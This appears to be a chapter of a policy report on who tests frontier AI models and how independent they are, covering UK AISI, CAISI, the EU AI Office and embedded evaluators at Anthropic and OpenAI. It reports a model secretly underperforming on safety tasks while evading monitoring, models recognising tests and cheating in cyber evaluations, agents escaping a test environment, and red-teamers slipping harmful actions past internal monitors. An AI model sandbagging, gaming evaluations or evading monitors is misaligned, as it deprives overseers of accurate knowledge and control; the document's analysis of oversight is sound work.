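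On 1 December, UK AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Applying the rule for zero successes in reverse, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even at that rate, chance would not plausibly explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

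UK AISI showed that GPT-6 Astra could get through a whole defended network on its own. The finding did not change OpenAI's rating, since the company had placed the model at its Critical level for hacking three months earlier. But it added evidence that OpenAI's tests had not provided, because the company's experts had tested attacks on a browser and an operating system.

The network had weaknesses, however. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. One of Windows' main security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security staff were looking for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to TRT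 Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that customers get the model with stricter safeguards.

A less dramatic American test is the best example of a government finding something the developer had missed. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two that were new to OpenAI. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they combined them with a different kind of attack, which worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success of voluntary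 cooperation. The company has an interest in presenting it that way, but it also had to admit that its own staff had overlooked the flaws.

### The limits that public testers share with developers

A public body may have different incentives from a developer, but it has to use the same imperfect methods.

Government testers find it as hard as anyone else to elicit a model's full ability. When UK AISI measures progress over time, it caps each of its short problems at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that the cap understates what current models can do. Without it, the best models solve so many of the problems that UK AISI can no longer estimate the limit of their ability. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest problems in every attempt. A test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them, and building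 a harder one takes months.

Models may also hold back on tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring had mostly failed to detect this. If a developer's own monitoring fails to detect underperformance, an outside tester with a few weeks and less information is likely to miss it too.

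A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently as a result. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. UK AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September finding on Astra, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own alignment tests in its system card.

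A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but it may also take liberties that it wouldn't take with real people. UK AISI couldn't determine what its agents had believed in July, when the targets were real. Testers have to choose between a live internet connection, which makes a test more realistic but can harm strangers, and a simulation, which protects them but gives the model more clues that nothing is at stake.

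Deadlines also restrict public testers, because the developer usually sets them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave UK AISI and CAISI eleven days before anyone could download the model. They tested its hacking ability together and called their assessment preliminary (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Computing power was probably not the main obstacle, since time and skilled people are much scarcer. At the median cost of $168 per run, all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, far less than five months of experts' work on the range.

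Scoring leaves the most room for judgment. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Suppose a model reaches the goal in eight runs out of ten but cheats in five of those eight, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the test. The success rate is 80% if testers count the cheating runs as successes, 30% if they count them as failures, and 60% (three out of five) if they discard them. Each rule is defensible. Cheating may show real skill that an attacker could use, but it doesn't show the skill the test was meant to measure.

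METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much scoring can affect a test's result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. UK AISI calculated from METR's earlier results that time horizons for software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. If a government required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under only two of the three scoring rules.

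## Independent evaluators between government and developer

A government with too few testers can set the rules and leave most of the testing to outside organisations. It could decide which evaluators are qualified, what developers must show them and what the evaluators may publish. The United States checks company accounts in roughly this way. Private firms audit listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit under government supervision, sets standards for those firms and inspects their work.

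Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for frontier AI. They don't want developers to grade their own work, or evaluation to depend entirely on governments having enough experts and moving fast enough.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside organisation that tests a model might give it a practice network and count how many times it breaks in. An organisation that audits the company would check whether its test networks are closed and whether anyone reads the alarms. Measuring the hacking ability of OpenAI's agents, however accurately, would not have revealed the security gap through which they reached Hugging Face, but an audit of the test environment might have.

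Auditors can also examine a developer's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR published two versions of the review, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Reviewers can do this kind of work without running a model, but they need to know what the company left out of its report.

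The independence of a test or audit depends partly on who selects the evaluator, who pays it and who can dismiss it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR therefore still relies on developers for access, which they can withdraw.

Developers also influence evaluators in smaller ways. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI read the review before publication. METR's draft had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version of it. OpenAI considers such unpublished drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. METR's conclusions stayed the same, and the removal is known only because METR disclosed it.

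### What an audit would let a reader believe

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit might, for example, examine a developer's claim that its monitoring software catches any agent that tries to leave a test environment.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine a single system. They could run the monitoring software on a set of recorded escapes and confirm that it catches them. A reader could then trust that the software works on those cases, if the company supplied the version it actually uses. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.

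At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. They might interview the staff who receive the alarms and check whether some agents run outside the monitored systems. A reader could then believe that the protection works in the company's daily practice, unless someone there was hiding something. AAL-2 is the proposal's near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.

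At AAL-3, auditors would make still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. In the example, they would have to establish that the company had not doctored its records or hidden a second set of agents. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now and call for research and pilot projects.

The levels would be useful even if no company got beyond AAL-2, because they would make it harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough audit. Each audit finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when the company changed the model or the software around it.

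The proposal leaves the auditing to private organisations, both commercial and nonprofit. To oversee them, it recommends a body modelled on the accounting board, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and would gain from a larger role for private auditors. The argument could still be right, but governments should probably get advice on it from people with less at stake.

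### Evaluators inside the company

Some of a developer's claims are hard to check from outside. The developer can give outsiders a copy of a model or a connection to it, but it can't easily give them its whole working environment, which includes thousands of agents, the programs that monitor them and the people who respond. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend bringing evaluators inside the company, usually into its offices. Sensitive material then stays on the premises, and an evaluator who notices something odd can ask the responsible engineer about it the same day.

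METR first tested a developer's internal monitoring in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator in such an exercise generally tries to get harmful actions past the monitor without setting off an alarm. METR's employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and an employee of the nonprofit Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities.

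Finding unknown flaws at two leading companies in such a short time is good evidence that outsiders can add something. It doesn't indicate that the remaining systems are sound, because the March pilot had one evaluator and covered a narrow range of internal activity. Two evaluators working separately could also roughly estimate how many flaws are left, which a single evaluator can't do. Suppose one finds six flaws and the other finds five, three of which the first also found. The second evaluator found half of the first one's six, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would make ten in total. Together they have found eight, leaving about two. The true number is higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

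The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a more difficult case, and it shows that on-site access is not enough if evaluators can't read what they find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood first got two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for six days in total. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

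Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would give evaluators any information they ask for unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious problems would go to the board or a similar body. Evaluators would start taking particularly serious unresolved problems to a government only as the practice matures.

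Developers have reasonable worries about this. Evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and will take up engineers' time. They may also find something that ends up in court. But banks and nuclear plants have long had inspectors on site, and the paper suggests ordinary precautions such as vetting evaluators and limiting what they can take home.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

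In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give outsiders employee-like access. The negotiations that followed were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

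Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.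 Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work sounds closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, although it will also publish findings.

The terms at the two companies differ, as a comparison of METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows.

| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
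| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Equal to that of internal risk staff, with reasons for any refusal | Roughly equal to that of internal risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
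| Talking to staff | Interviews, meetings and messages | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses the employees |
| Publication | At least quarterly, with narrow redactions | METR's own assessments, with redactions that it can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, goes further and disputes that the assessments are independent, since OpenAI often approves each member of a team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed in October. The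 critics seem right that the programme falls short of the promise, but a limited programme with capable evaluators is still better than what OpenAI had before.

Anthropic's arrangement also looks less generous for evaluators other than METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. But it has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it may extend SecureBio's rights after the review.

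Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners have permanent offices inside the largest banks. The most important difference, which the comparison leaves out, is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for the regulator and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings.

By early December, the six METR employees had been inside Anthropic for less than two months, and OpenAI's assessors had just begun. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had written such reviews before it got the new access. It's too early to judge what the access adds.

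### Legal duties and voluntary promises

On paper, the EU's Code of Practice goes further than these promises. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can do without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment, or if it looked early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

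Evaluators who gain access may still see little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They add that external evaluators often have to work with limited access, information and time.

The AI Office has begun developing a scoring system for evaluators because it was unclear who counts as "adequately qualified" and "independent". It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but wanted clearer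 criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change, and is not law.

If the AI Office set strict criteria for independence, such as excluding anyone with a recent contract with a developer, few experienced evaluators would qualify, and more developers could claim that they had searched and found nobody. The Office could limit this by publishing a list of organisations it considers qualified. A developer would then struggle to make that claim unless every organisation on the list was busy.

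On 27 November, the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its *Call for participants* seeks proposals on almost everything that the companies have so far settled in private contracts. It asks, for example, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, who should resolve disputes about scope, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation of models with systemic risk, so if the Office came to treat embedded evaluation as the state of the art, it could argue that every developer of such a model should adopt it.

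The clearest duty in the United States is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. The auditor therefore checks the company rather than the model. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year with a dangerous model, as long as it did what it had promised. The audit would still expose a developer that skipped tests it had promised, something outsiders can rarely discover today.

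Two California bills introduced in 2025 take other approaches. The original version of SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection against damages claims. This protection gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it also reduces the share of any harm that they have to pay for. The trade makes sense only if the certifiers are strict, and a developer that can choose among several has reason to pick a lenient one. AB 1405 would create a public register in which AI auditors must enrol and a channel for reporting auditor misconduct.

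The White House Accord of 29 September has no legal force. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI presents its November programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the programme didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. A weak agreement can thus let a company be judged by an easier standard, though it also gets commitments from companies such as Meta that had promised less.

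| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, from those who are qualified | Normally the developer | The developer | For signatories, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, which still needs an audit every year | Yes, from 2028 |
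| California's SB 813, original version | The developer, from bodies the state approves | Normally the developer | The developer; the state can withdraw approval | No, certification is optional |
| White House Accord | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody; METR accepts no payment | Anthropic | No law requires it |

### Hungary's proposal

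Hungary wants public authorities to choose the evaluators who work inside AI laboratories. In October, it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to 444, a Hungarian news site, the experts would work with a developer during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow down or stop a model they considered too dangerous. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that the evaluators would need vetting and security clearance in advance. Hungary's paper also proposes a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model.

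Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that the companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough and that governments have to take over the idea. Several EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation on keeping AI under control when they met in Brussels on 1 December, but Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* doesn't report any of them endorsing the team.

The proposal addresses a gap, because the Commission can rarely examine a model before release and embedded evaluators can't stop anything. But it would almost certainly need new legislation, because a power to halt training goes well beyond the Commission's power under the AI Act to restrict a model's sale. Most of the laboratories are also in the United States. The EU could make access for its team a condition of selling in Europe, but the US government already objects to European technology rules and would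 be unlikely to welcome foreign officials with a say over its leading companies' research.

The team would also need a standard for its decisions. METR's employees can publish a worrying but uncertain finding and let others argue about it. An official who can stop a training run has to decide whether such a finding justifies a delay, and the developer will want to know who is liable if the official is wrong.

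### When the developer chooses its evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer may come to share the developer's interest in a good result. Suppose an evaluator has a contract with a developer that would bring in 10 million euros over the next five years. If a critical report lowers its chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 60%, honesty costs it 3 million euros on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and the evaluator would then lose 20 million euros of other business, leniency costs it 1 million on average, so it does better financially by being lenient.

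Each of the usual remedies changes one of these numbers. If a government appoints the evaluator, the developer can't take the contract away, which removes the 3 million from the calculation. Having all developers pay into a fund that someone else distributes has a similar effect. For example, the American agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and employs the examiners itself. A body that checked evaluators by repeating a sample of their work could raise the chance of exposure. If that chance rose above 15%, the evaluator in the example would do better to be honest, even with the developer paying.

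Good evidence for these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other testers repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

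The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show whether the lottery, the fund or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. It's also easier to check an auditor who measures smoke than one who judges whether a model is hiding its intentions. Still, the pressure that affected the Gujarat auditors so strongly would probably affect people who evaluate AI too.

Rotation and cooling-off periods deal with personal ties. An evaluator who has shared an office with a company's engineers for three years may find it hard to write that they were careless, and harder still if the company might offer a job. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. But rotating individuals doesn't change the contract, which belongs to their employer. Rotating whole organisations would, but it would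 also remove people who have just learned how a very complicated company works. With so few qualified organisations, the same ones would also soon return.

Publication rights are the easiest remedy, and a company can grant them without waiting for a law. They make it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding, but their value depends on the exceptions. CNA reports that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. At Anthropic, for example, METR has no access to the details of model architecture, even though the architecture could affect whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a firm deadline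 the developer could block publication indefinitely.

None of these measures fully covers an evaluator like METR, which takes no money and has nothing to gain from a pooled fund. It needs access, which only the developer can grant. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. In the EU, the Commission can give such a right to experts it appoints under Article 92, though usually only after a model's release. Before release, a government could require developers to admit an evaluator from an approved list and forbid them to dismiss it without the regulator's consent. The developer could still have a say in which evaluator is chosen, which might preserve the cooperation that makes embedded work productive, but it could no longer end an evaluation because it disliked the results.

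## What public evaluators need to be competent and independent

A public body with a legal right to test a model still needs people who can run the test, computers to run it on and a safe place to keep the results. It also answers to politicians, who may have their own reasons for wanting a model to do well or badly.

### The EU's evaluators

Unit A3 of the European Commission's AI Office supervises models with systemic risk. It had 37 officials when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on Politico's reporting. The Associated Press, in a story on WTOP, reported 38 "additional" staff. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The three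 figures probably describe the same team at different times or counted differently. If the 38 had joined an existing team of about 40, the unit would have had nearly 80 people, which neither of the other figures supports.

The Commission has had trouble staffing the unit. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025 it had no permanent head, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, also led the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. He may not need that experience, since a head of unit doesn't run the tests and the unit needs someone who knows the Commission's procedures. The long vacancy was more damaging, because the unit should have been recruiting specialists during that time.

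Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Private companies can pay such people far more, but pay isn't the only problem. At least two AI Office employees left for UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain wants the Commission to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay.

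*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office planned in late 2025 to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement of the AI Act and for a sandbox in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. The plan may therefore do little for model testing.

The unit can also get outside help. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in assessing general-purpose models, and the Commission employs scientists at its Joint Research Centre. Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still have to decide which tests to order, notice when a result is wrong and defend the findings in court. To do that, officials need much of the same expertise as the contractors. Christoph also warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

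He reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present unit, because the planned staff and budget looked inadequate. He doesn't give the calculation behind the number. As a rough check, the workload estimated by Stein and colleagues implies that 120 of the 160 could test thirty models a year in depth, leaving 40 to read model reports, send requests and prepare cases. Pour Demain's number is therefore reasonable if the Commission wants to test about thirty models a year, and generous if it wants to test five.

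### British and American budgets

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI therefore also has more money per employee, which it can spend on salaries, computing or contractors.

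According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer also found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that UK AISI does better work, since CAISI may have reported its findings in secret.

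In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would allow up to $20 million, while an earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. Both figures are limits on what could be spent, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

### Computing power and time

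A public body needs less hardware to test a closed model than an open-weight one, because the closed model normally runs on the developer's servers. The developer has to provide enough capacity, which the Commission can order but British and American evaluators have to request. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so testers need at least a server with eight of the largest AI chips to run it comfortably. They need many more chips to train it further and find out whether its safeguards survive.

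The EU has plenty of public computing power. It has set up 19 "AI factories", computing centres open to researchers and start-ups, and is preparing seven larger ones for around 30 billion euros, according to Report's *Costa* (2026). Reserving a small share of this capacity would probably cover the AI Office's needs.

More computing power shortens a test only up to a point. Three hundred runs of 42.6 hours each, as on UK AISI's harder cyber range, take about 53 days if testers run ten at a time and about 11 if they run fifty. Someone then has to read what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told AP that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way. If each run takes an hour to read, four people will need about two weeks to read all 300. AI tools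 can help sort the records, but someone must also check the tools.

Testers with only a few weeks before release don't have time to design a test. UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so a public body has to employ people between launches and have its tests ready when a model arrives. It could also start testing an earlier checkpoint and repeat only the most important tests on the final version. That would save time, but the developer would have to share the model before finishing it.

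### Access as a security risk

Public evaluators want access to models with the safeguards removed, which is the version a criminal would most like to steal. Their notes are also sensitive, because anyone who obtained a list of working jailbreaks could use it to bypass a model's safeguards.

Each additional copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. If each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and ten public bodies each held one, the chance of losing at least one that year would be almost 10%. The chance may be higher for a government laboratory that holds models from several companies, since one break-in could yield all of them. In a letter of 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, warned of adversaries stealing American technology, though he was not referring to any particular laboratory (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing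 Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's servers, through accounts that expire when the test ends. They should ask for a copy of the model only when a test requires one, and keep it apart from their notes on how to defeat the safeguards. If the developer has switched off its logs for the test, only the evaluators' own logs can reveal that someone is using a stolen account.

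Some tests still need a secure government site, particularly those that use classified knowledge of weapons. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The Commission has not yet said publicly where it would keep a dangerous model, which gives a developer a good argument for delay.

### Dependence on companies

Public bodies recruit from the companies they test because few other people know how to do the work. Simon Möller, who leads the AI safety work in the Commission's unit, came from Google. Wout Schellaert did safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in 2025, and has since left. People who have worked at a developer may know which tests it tends to rush, and a public body that refused to hire them would lose that knowledge.

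A public evaluator can require staff hired from AI developers to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and impose a waiting period before they return to industry. All these rules make recruitment harder, and in a team of 40, excluding two people from a case could remove the team's only virologists.

Companies also supply evaluators with tools. Testers use language models to write tasks, simulate computers and grade results, and a model from the developer under test may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Adan and colleagues cite research on how people who rely on a company's infrastructure can feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose future access, even if nobody censors them. In their view, an evaluator only partly controls computing credits from a company, because the company can withdraw them.

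Adan and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence by whether it can choose its targets, publish freely, continue with later models and attack a model without risking its own access. The three public bodies differ considerably on these criteria.

| | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model without the developer's approval | Yes, once the model is on the EU market | Only versions that anyone can obtain | Only versions that anyone can obtain |
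| Publish its findings | Yes, apart from confidential material | Yes, apart from confidential material | Officials paused its public reports in June 2026 |
| Keep testing later models | Yes, by law | While developers agree | While developers agree |
| Attack a model without risking its access | Yes | The developer could withdraw access | The developer could withdraw access |

The AI Office has the strongest formal position, but it has not yet shown that it can use it. UK AISI has much more experience but a weaker right to continue its work.

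### Dependence on politicians

CAISI's experience in April 2026 shows how quickly a government can weaken its own evaluator. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and dropped him after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

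A director who has just left a developer has a conflict of interest when he judges its models. But the department could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, so the quarrel with the company seems the likelier explanation.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing to direct CAISI's parent institute (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

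In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources and is recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Internal testing was expected to continue. AP confirmed in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. One argument for the pause is security, since a detailed report on a model's weapons-related capabilities could help the wrong people. But UK AISI publishes findings while withholding dangerous details.

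The pause also had at least one exception. CAISI and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after its launch in July. If the American government publishes weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones, readers have reason to doubt the comparison, however good the tests are. Budd, a member of the president's party, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, partly because its reports had warned businesses about Chinese models.

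The administration also made important decisions without much input from CAISI. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics told AP that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible, but Cairncross was one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

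Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but a minister could still dismiss its director or withhold a report. A stronger law would give the director a fixed term and require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, unless the government gave a written security reason for delay.

Britain and the EU need similar protections. UK AISI belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties probably help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but they also give ministers a chance to influence the findings. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European AI companies to succeed. The office could come under pressure to be lenient with an American developer during a trade dispute, or with a European one at any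 time.

### When a test looks like approval

A government test can make developers less careful even if it is accurate. Suppose a developer's own tests find 80% of a model's serious flaws and a government test finds half of the rest, so 10% reach customers. If the developer starts to rely on the government test and finds only 60% itself, 20% reach customers, the same share as if it had kept finding 80% and there were no government test.

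Official approval can also weaken liability. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that passing the federal regulator's strictest review shields a medical device's maker from most state-law damages claims. A developer whose model had passed a government evaluation might ask for similar protection.

American car safety is a better example. The government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, as AP describes, but doesn't approve each model before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars and remain responsible for them.

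An AI evaluator can copy this by reporting which abilities it tested, for how long and with what access, and by never announcing that a model has "passed". It can also require the developer to submit its own assessment first. If the developer says its model can't break into a defended network and officials then watch the model do it, they have evidence of both a poor assessment and a dangerous model. Testing randomly chosen models in depth would also help, because a developer that can't predict a test has less reason to leave the work to the government.

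### Sharing the work between countries

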